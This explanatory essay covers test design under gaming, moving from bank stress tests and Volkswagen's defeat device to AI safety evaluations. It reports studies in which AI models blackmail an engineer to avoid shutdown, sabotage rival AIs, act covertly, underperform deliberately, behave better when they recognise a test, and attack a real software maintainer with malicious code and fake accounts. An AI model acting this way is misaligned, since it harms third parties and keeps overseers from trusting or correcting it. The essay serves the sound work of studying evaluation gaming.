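Bank stress tests are an example. The regulator uses mathematical models to project how much capital each bank would have left after an imaginary recession. The bank's holdings, the models and the scenario determine the result, with no fresh random sample, so a bank that knew the models and the scenario could check whether a portfolio would pass before buying it. Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test".

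*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) analyses a bank that chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only an estimate from its model. The bank passes the test if it buys the safe asset, or if it buys the risky one and the estimate is high enough.

Suppose the safe asset always pays $1. The risky asset pays $2 in normal times and less than $1 in a crisis, which has a 10% chance. A crisis that leaves the bank short of cash also costs society $8.50. The bank ignores that cost, so it always prefers the risky asset. Society is better off with the risky asset only if it pays more than 50 cents in a crisis.

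If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even if the bank knows the asset is worth less than 50 cents in a crisis. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to consider the chance of failing. Suppose failing costs it $2. It will then buy a 50-cent asset only if the chance of passing is at least 70%, so a hard test deters it from buying some assets that would benefit society. The regulator can fix this by lowering the pass mark until a 50-cent asset has a 70% chance of passing. The bank then buys only assets worth at least 50 cents in a crisis.

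Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy always beats full disclosure if the regulator can adjust the pass mark freely. But telling the bank only whether the estimate is high or low can be better than complete secrecy, especially if the bank is inclined to take risks. Full disclosure can also beat secrecy when the regulator has to use the same pass mark for very different banks.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study how to protect a public test from applicants who can fake the inputs. One of their examples is the "defeat device", software that reduces a car's emissions only during a test. They find that the best test usually has a pass mark stricter than the actual requirement.

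Suppose approval is worth $100 million to a carmaker and hiding each gram of emissions per kilometre costs $10 million. If the pass mark is 10 grams below the legal limit, the maker of an illegal car would have to hide more than 10 grams, which costs more than approval is worth. The maker of a car 4 grams below the limit can hide the other 6 grams for $60 million and pass. The test then separates legal cars from illegal ones perfectly, though the makers of many legal cars have to cheat.

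If the pass mark can't be that strict, the best test may have to approve some illegal cars. With a mark only 6 grams below the limit, the maker of a car just over the limit could spend $60 million on cheating and come out $40 million ahead. Giving that car a 40% chance of approval if the maker doesn't cheat removes the incentive to cheat. When cheating costs nothing, the test gives no useful information unless the regulator can detect cheating.

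Unlike bank regulators, a chatbot tester can publish the formula, the error level and the kinds of harm it looks for, then draw new secret prompts for each test. Developers can aim well below the limit but can't calculate their result in advance. Secret prompts help less if a learned cost model grades the answers, because the model will miss the same kinds of harm each time.

### The Federal Reserve opens its models

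The Federal Reserve has moved towards disclosing its stress-test models. Until 2018 it described them only in broad terms, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it gave more detail on some equations and showed how the models worked on hypothetical loan portfolios. Banking groups sued in 2024, and Hintze (2026) reports that they blamed opaque models for volatile results.

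In October 2025, Federal Reserve staff asked the board to publish the models for public comment (*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, 2025). The following February, the Federal Reserve (2026) left the capital requirements that depend on the test unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that reflected the comments.

The board adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Federal Reserve will now invite comments every year on the scenarios and major model changes, and from 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍's Wallstreetcn report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, it expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against,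 warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

It is too early to say who is right. All the large banks passed in 2026, after the models became public, but they had also passed before then. A perfect pass rate can't show whether banks have reduced their risks or moved them to places the models miss.

### Who sets the tests for frontier AI

Developers of the most advanced AI models still largely choose their own safety tests. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027. Illinois has gone further with a law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the law as the first in any US state to do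 so.

A developer that chooses both the test and the model can pick an error level that suits it, so the C/R rule deters bluffing only if someone else sets the error level or controls the reward. An independent auditor with access to internal records could also count the developer's unreported models and failed attempts, which would help outsiders estimate how many passes are false certificates.

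## What a model learns when it is trained on the test

An auditor who counts a developer's failed attempts also needs to know what the developer did after each one. The developer can discard the failed model and train a new one by another method, which uses the test only to select models. Or the developer can train the model against the test, by penalising it whenever it fails or by training it on cases like those in the test. Either approach can produce a model that passes, but the pass may be much weaker evidence of safety if the model was trained on the test.

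### Selecting models and training them

A 2025 post on the LessWrong forum, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains the difference with an example. A developer has a list of training methods, 90% of which produce misaligned models, meaning models inclined to act against their developers' intentions. The developer's test for misalignment passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Any misaligned model that fails would pass after a very small change to its weights.

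Suppose the developer picks methods at random and discards every model that fails. Of all the models trained, 9% are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass, so half of the passing models are aligned. Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training will probably find the small change that lets a misaligned model pass. Nearly every misaligned model then passes, and only about 10% of passing models are aligned, the same share as with no test. According to the post, the 50% follows from arithmetic, whereas the 10% is a judgement about the path training is likely to take.

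The post compares this to trying to give £1 million to someone who speaks French by testing whether people can translate one sentence. The test works well if you ask strangers in the street, but not if you put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, because then anyone can look up the translation first.

A less extreme example shows what training on the test has to achieve. Suppose 20% of a developer's models are bad, meaning they break the requirement, and the test passes 95% of good models and 10% of bad ones. Training on the test raises the pass rate of bad models to 60%, but it may also reduce the share of bad models. The earlier formula for false certificates gives the last column.

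| Use of the test | Bad models before the test | Bad models that pass | Bad models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 20% | 10% | 2.6% |
| Training, with no fewer bad models | 20% | 60% | 13.6% |
| Training, with half as many bad models | 10% | 60% | 6.6% |

In the last row, training has helped a lot, but a model that passes is still more than twice as likely to be bad as it would be under selection alone.

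Real development falls between these two uses. The post concedes that developers let test scores guide what they try next, but argues that this is still much closer to random selection than gradient descent is. A developer who reads the failed answers and writes training examples to match them comes much closer to training on the test, even if the training algorithm never uses the test itself.

The selection calculation also assumes that each new model is an independent draw. A commenter on the post objected that methods may well succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all the developer's methods produce bad models and an 80% chance that they all produce good ones. A developer who retries until a model passes will release a bad one 20% of the time, so the test does not reduce the risk. But one failure raises the chance that all the methods are bad to 82%, and if the developer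 gives up after one failure, only 2.6% of the models that pass are bad.

### When training on the test helps

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that neither use of a test is always better. In the terms of the earlier formula (q for the share of bad models, a and b for the pass rates of bad and good ones), the odds that a passing model is bad are

(a / b) × q / (1 − q)

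Training on the test can change all three quantities, and it makes a pass more trustworthy only if this product falls. In the example, a rises sixfold, so q / (1 − q) must fall to less than a sixth of its old value, which means reducing the share of bad models from 20% to below 4%. If training makes every model pass, the test no longer separates good models from bad ones, and training alone must bring the share of bad models below 2.6%.

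If bad models end up passing a test more often than good ones, the developer would do better to ignore it. The reply mentions a test that favours models that confess to very few mistakes. A dishonest model can learn to confess to none, while a mostly good model with small faults may keep admitting them.

The formula covers only models that pass, and discarding the rest can be expensive. In the LessWrong example, 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one. In the reply's hypothetical, each training run costs $10 billion. A developer who can afford only one run, and will release the result whatever the test shows, should care only about the share of bad models, so training that cuts this share from 20% to 10% is clearly worthwhile.

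The reply also disputes how much it matters that a small change in weights separates failing from passing. If the rest of the training objective already gives bad models that fail the test a ten-unit advantage over bad models that pass, an extra one-unit penalty for failing may change very little.

The timing of this training may matter more. A weak model can't easily fake passing, so early training on the test might shape how the model behaves in general, before it can pass dishonestly. By the end of training every model might pass, which would make the test useless for choosing among them, but more of the models would be good. The argument depends on early dispositions lasting through later training, and the reply includes no experiment showing that they do.

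### What the training may have taught

Whether the share of bad models falls depends on what the models learn. Training can teach the property that the test is supposed to measure, such as honesty under pressure. It can also teach the particular items, or a habit that covers only cases like them. Or it can teach the model how to behave when someone is testing it. Each of these would produce a different pattern of results:

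| What the model learned | New items of the same kind | Tests of a different kind | Cases the model takes to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property | good | good | good |
| The particular items | poor | poor | poor |
| A habit for similar cases | good | poor | good only if similar |
| How to behave when tested | good | good if recognisable as tests | poor |

All four kinds of model do well on the original items. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that behaviour within a test can't show whether a model that responds to the test's features has merely overfitted to them or uses them to pursue different aims in different settings. The paper argues that the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as other situations or the model's internal activity.

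A model can pass a test and misbehave elsewhere without recognising any test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which a fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. They asked the model eight general questions, 100 times each, and found no misaligned answers. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

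Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result with computer code. Earlier research had shown that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, and that mixing in ordinary helpful conversations seems to prevent this. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples, the rate was 22.3%.

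Further training didn't remove the problem either. Models trained first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations could do well on the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained code-like cues. The scores were accurate for those questions, but a developer could easily have taken them as proof that the further training had worked for every kind of prompt.

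### Honeypots and ethical advice

Anthropic had to fix a failure of this general kind in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competing AI's work. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt the model with a harmful way to reach its goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training that might stop this behavior.

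The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypots similar to the test, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't choose the harmful option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then changed how Claude wrote the example responses by giving it extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to be open about what it was doing. They removed these instructions before training, so the model saw only the responses, which now included more reasoning about ethics. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data (about 85 million tokens).

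However, training on honeypots didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. This result resembles the 13.6% row of the earlier table, where bad models pass more often but are no less common. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

The data that generalized best consisted of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm, and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of this data, which contained no honeypots, reduced honeypot misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot data had. The model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audits. Because the advice was so different from the honeypots, a better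 honeypot score is stronger evidence that the model learned something general than it would be after training on honeypots.

The quality of the advice seems to have mattered a lot. Claude revised every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely below the original 22%. The honeypot responses weren't revised this way, which makes the comparison with honeypot training harder to interpret. Honeypot training might have carried over better if they had been.

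Before training a model on conversations, Kutasov and colleagues trained it on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, so at least some early changes last.

Anthropic used honeypot training on two released models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate is near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that honeypot training was the cause. All these results come from Anthropic, which designed both the training and the audits.

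### Suppressing the signs of a test

Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on cases unlike those it was trained on, which suggests that it learned a narrow habit. It may also have learned how to behave when tested. On 100 honeypots similar to its training data, it never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that they associated with tests or fiction. Suppressing the most effective patterns raised misbehaviour from zero to 8% or 9%. With most of the others, it was between zero and 5%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen patterns caused no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't simply a result of disturbing the model.

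The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the same honeypots. With only 100 scenarios, the difference between 9% and 11% could easily be chance, so recognising the test might explain most of the improvement. But the 9% is the highest result from 14 patterns, so chance has probably inflated it somewhat.

Other scenarios show a clearer improvement. In 50 scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage research, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that awareness of testing accounts for part of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour on some tests, but not all of it.

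### Training against scheming

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a related study in 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means pursuing a misaligned goal while hiding it. The study used a method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it acts. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* (2025), the training of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had four steps:

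1. The researchers gave a model rules against scheming and recorded what it did in about 950 artificial situations that encouraged it to break rules secretly.
2. They kept the records with good outcomes and good reasoning.
3. They trained the model on those records with the rules removed.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning.

They then ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 situations in all, to look for covert actions such as sabotage, deception and deliberate underperformance.

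| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions before training | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| Covert actions after training | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Stated awareness of a test before training | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Stated awareness of a test after training | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Evaluations that still found covert actions | 5 of 26 | 4 of 26 |

The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to test whether awareness affected behaviour. Removing signs of awareness raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness therefore reduced covert actions. But both experiments started from rates far above the 0.4% and 0.3% in the table, so they can't show how much of the overall drop was due to awareness.

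If the table's rates describe the same runs, they limit how much of the drop in covert actions could be due to awareness that the models stated. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of runs. Even if all of those runs would otherwise have contained a covert action, its covert action rate would have been 4.9%, still far below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives at most 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. Stated awareness can therefore explain at most about a third of the drop for o3 and two thirds for o4-mini. Awareness that the models didn't state could explain more.

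The training also left some hidden behaviour in place. In one experiment, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a hypothetical model called "GPT-5", then gave it the anti-scheming training. The second training suppressed the goal in most contexts, but the model still gave misaligned responses 36% of the time when communicating with "trusted allies". In another experiment, further reinforcement learning to improve o4-mini's capabilities raised its rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%.

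No independent group appears to have repeated the study, but OpenAI reused some of the test situations in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). OpenAI followed o3 through its ordinary alignment training, without the anti-scheming training, and counted how often the model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it.

The results varied widely between scenarios. In one that tempted the model to falsify a log, reasoning about grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about grading. In an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a quiz where a high score would keep the model from being deployed, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour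 rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

OpenAI suggests why alignment training may leave this reasoning in place. When a model guesses wrong about what the grader wants, training may only improve its guessing, because that takes a smaller change than replacing guesswork with the intended motives. In related evidence from a different setting, *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight, in a model that showed almost no awareness of evaluation before or after training.

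Developers could also train directly for consistency between testing and use. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* (2026) does this by training models on synthetic documents about cooperating with evaluators. In its experiments, cooperating means not changing behaviour when the model recognises a test. In several comparisons, this training closed 70% to 100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in use. But a model could learn to look consistent only in tests of consistency, so developers who train this way still have to measure the gap with cases that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

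## Models that recognise when they are being tested

Cases that a model won't recognise as tests are hard to find, and making the test larger doesn't remove the need for them. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, more test data only make the estimate of its harm rate under test more precise. Its harm rate in use can be far higher, and a larger test won't bring the upper confidence bound closer to that rate.

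### How more data can make things worse

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts in use, five times the limit, but never when it recognises a test prompt. If it recognises a share r of the test prompts, its harm rate under test is 5% × (1 − r). The table shows its chance of passing the 299-prompt test and a 10,000-prompt test, which uses the same exact bound and allows up to 83 harmful answers.

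| Test prompts recognised | Harm rate under test | Chance of passing 299 prompts | Chance of passing 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 in 4.6 million | practically none |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 22% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 86% | nearly 100% |

When the model recognises that it is being tested 90% of the time, the small test still catches it more than three times out of four. The large test almost never does, because its bound is close to 0.5%. The arithmetic is correct, and the independence proof still holds for the harm rate under test.

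Keeping the test prompts secret doesn't help, because the model only has to notice that it is being tested. The same prompt can get a harmless answer during the test and a harmful one in use, which differs from ordinary distribution shift, where users start sending different prompts.

More test prompts can help if the tester knows an upper limit on the share the model recognises. If the model recognises at most 80%, its harm rate in use is at most five times its harm rate under test, so the tester can require a bound below 0.2%, which takes 1,497 prompts with no harmful answers. If the limit is 99%, it takes about 30,000. But this calculation assumes the prompts most likely to draw harmful answers are no easier to recognise than the rest, and a request for help with a weapon probably looks more like a test than a request for a recipe does.

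### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car regulators had this problem before AI developers did. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that checked for signs of a laboratory test, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned. The car ran its full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road, so repeating the test would have produced the same good result.

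In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit. In September 2015, US regulators publicly accused Volkswagen of using software that detected emissions tests, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

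The European Union was already preparing road tests, and it made them part of the approval process for new car models from September 2017. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in these tests. The researchers had not needed to know how the software worked, or even that it existed, because they measured the cars on the road, where emissions mattered.

### How well models tell tests from use

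Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can pick up a similar ability from training without anyone intending it. Whether this matters for a safety test depends on three separate things: whether the model recognises the test, whether it says so, and whether it then behaves differently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

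An AUROC isn't a recognition rate. A model can recognise more tests by being more suspicious, but it then mistakes more real prompts for tests too. Suppose the model in the example is suspicious enough to recognise 99% of test prompts, so it passes the 299-prompt test 86% of the time. It also gives a harmless answer to every real prompt that it mistakes for a test. If its scores for tests and for real prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, the results are:

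| AUROC | Real prompts mistaken for tests | Harm rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 94% | 0.3% |
| 0.83 | 84% | 0.8% |
| 0.92 | 63% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 17% | 4.2% |

In the first two rows, the model mistakes real use for a test so often that it meets the 1% limit. Weak recognition can still cause false certificates. For example, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that recognises 90% of tests has a harm rate of 1.5% in use and passes 22% of the time. The danger is much greater when recognition is nearly perfect.

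Recognition of standard tests may already be nearly perfect. In OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified transcripts of its own behaviour. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. If the model in the example had those rates, it would pass the 299-prompt test at least about 85% of the time while doing harm on 4.7% of real prompts.

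GPT-5.2's classifications seemed to depend mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in smaller models. Of 37 open models with up to 32 billion weights, 24 did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. The paper compares this with a human score of 0.819, which is lower than the 0.92 above, probably because it covers only chats. Instruction tuning raised a model's AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in weights raised it by only about 0.07.

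They then varied the prompts' format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance because they had mostly been recognising the format. Recognising the format is still enough to undermine a test written in the usual way, but a tester can change the format.

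### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Counting how often a model mentions a test is the easiest way to look for recognition, but it misses a lot. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models wrote with their internal activity. They used a probe, a simple formula that scores a model's internal activity, and built it from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a test or real use. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. (Picking the best of many layers makes this figure somewhat optimistic.)

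The models rarely put any such recognition into words. On 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint of it. The probe also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation was never above 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for random patterns. But when the researchers pushed the internal activity towards the "test" side, three of the four models they tried mentioned tests more often, while results for the fourth were erratic.

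In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found neurons whose activity changed when a model's written reasoning mentioned a test, then held 5,000 of them at their usual level. The share of answers that mentioned a test fell from 13–52%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less. Doing the same to 5,000 randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

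The two studies seem to disagree about when in training this ability develops. Both looked at Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published versions from several stages of training. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal signal was already present after initial training, strengthened when the model learned from example answers, and then stayed stable. Feng and colleagues found that mentions of tests and the number of neurons linked to them both increased by a large amount late in training, after reinforcement learning.

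Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Heidari and colleagues' stable result came from the probe. In their larger Olmo model, the share of answers with some hint of a test also rose at the last stage, from 3.8% to 6.1%. Reinforcement learning may do more to make a model write about tests than to help it recognise them. The studies also used different prompts, with Feng and colleagues using harmful requests.

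### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model's behaviour seems to depend on what kind of test it thinks it is facing. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave Qwen3-32B each of 55 harmful requests 500 times and sorted the answers by what the model wrote about testing in its reasoning.

| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of answers that refused |
|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% |
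| A test of the model's abilities | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 79.8% |

Some of the difference arises because certain requests both look more like safety tests and draw more refusals. But Zhuang and Aranguri still found a gap when they compared answers to the same request. Across 55 requests, the model complied on average 57% of the time when it mentioned an ability test and 25% when it mentioned a safety test. They chose the requests that prompted the most talk of testing, so the effect on ordinary requests may be smaller.

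This doesn't show that mentioning the test caused the refusals. The researchers also inserted sentences about each kind of test into reasoning that had none. Compliance changed, but their paper reports an increase in some places and a decrease in others, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. They also cut the reasoning off just before the model mentioned a test and let it continue. The model went on to mention the same kind of test 66% of the time, so the request and the earlier reasoning had apparently already made that mention likely.

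Feng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Holding the neurons steady made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests, even when its reasoning never mentioned a test. They estimate that the missing mentions explain only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, which doesn't depend on noticing a test. The rest could come from unspoken recognition or other internal changes. In contrast, Zhuang and Aranguri cite earlier work on another model, Kimi K2.5, in which the sentence about testing did itself change behaviour.

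Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader, and 12.2% of those described as a real situation. Nayan and colleagues argue that benchmarks make models look safer than they are, but these averages don't support that, since the models complied least often when the situation was described as real. Steering the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, towards "test" made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues' results would suggest.

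Other studies have found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which mentioning a test had limited influence on behaviour, and another in which only 5 of 25 models complied noticeably more in one setting than in the other. Models commonly recognise tests, but how much this distorts a safety test varies by model and type of test, so testers have to measure the distortion each time.

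### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

Models can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it treated its targets as characters in the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise's scope that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

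In October the institute published replays of the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers restarted the task just before the model submitted the malicious code, and used another program to simulate the internet. They added up to 16 statements to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise.

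The added statements changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but didn't stop it from attacking. With about four of them, when asked separately, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, but many human programmers' projects also contain one. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported this conclusion. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task, but they had no access to the training details that could confirm this.

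They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

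With 300 clean runs, Opus 5.5 has in effect passed the 299-prompt test. The exact bound puts its rate of attack below 1%, if we ignore that each exercise appears three times. But the newer Anthropic models suspected that someone was testing their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

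GPT-6 Astra's result could instead overstate how readily it would attack in real use. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated, and a model may attack more readily when its reasoning treats the situation as fake. Another reason GPT-5.5's clean record is weak evidence is that it mostly cited practical obstacles when it gave up on an attack, so it might attack if the task were easier.

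Suspicion of a test can therefore raise or lower the measured harm rate, because a model may behave better if it thinks someone is checking its conduct and worse if it thinks its victims are imaginary. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed signs of this in 0.76% of its own staff's work with them.

### More realistic tests

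Models recognise tests less often when the tests are more realistic, and even a partial reduction is useful. In the earlier example, reducing recognition from 99% to 80% cuts the unsafe model's chance of passing from 86% to 5%. Many models rely on format to recognise tests, so removing exam-style wording and standard file names is an easy first step.

Tests are harder to make realistic when models act through tools. The July exercise was realistic partly because its internet connection was real, which is also how outsiders became targets. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. A simulated internet protects outsiders but gives the model more clues that it is being tested. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of its replays because the model suspected a simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

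The tester also has to check whether the model recognised the test, and different checks give different answers. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercises were for, it named alignment testing 45% of the time, far more often than it had mentioned it unprompted. A direct question can suggest the answer, and a model can notice a test without mentioning it. A pass is therefore better evidence of safety if the model recognises few tests by every available measure.

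### Replaying real conversations

A developer can replay real use instead of imitating it. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how often each would occur after release. Once the model was released, the researchers checked the forecasts by applying the same graders to real conversations with it.

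GPT-5.2 labelled replays and real conversations as tests at similar rates, which differed by a factor of no more than 2.6 on all three measures the researchers used. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, so it labelled at most about 14% of the replays that way. If the model in the example recognised 14% of its tests, it would have a harm rate under test of 4.3% and only about a 1 in 500,000 chance of passing.

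The forecasts were informative but imprecise. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed comparison with a standard set of difficult prompts, replays were right 92% of the time and the standard prompts 54%. But for GPT-5.4, replays did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

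The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the real one. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold. A certificate based on these replays would have to allow for such errors, because the usual confidence bound covers only random sampling error.

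Tool use is also a problem here, because a new model may take actions whose results nobody recorded. In a separate experiment on coding work, the researchers had another language model simulate the results. When the simulating model had little information, a model trying to pick out the real record chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code and other aids, the error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

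Outside testers rarely have access to recent conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The public data could still give outsiders a rough check on a developer's figures.

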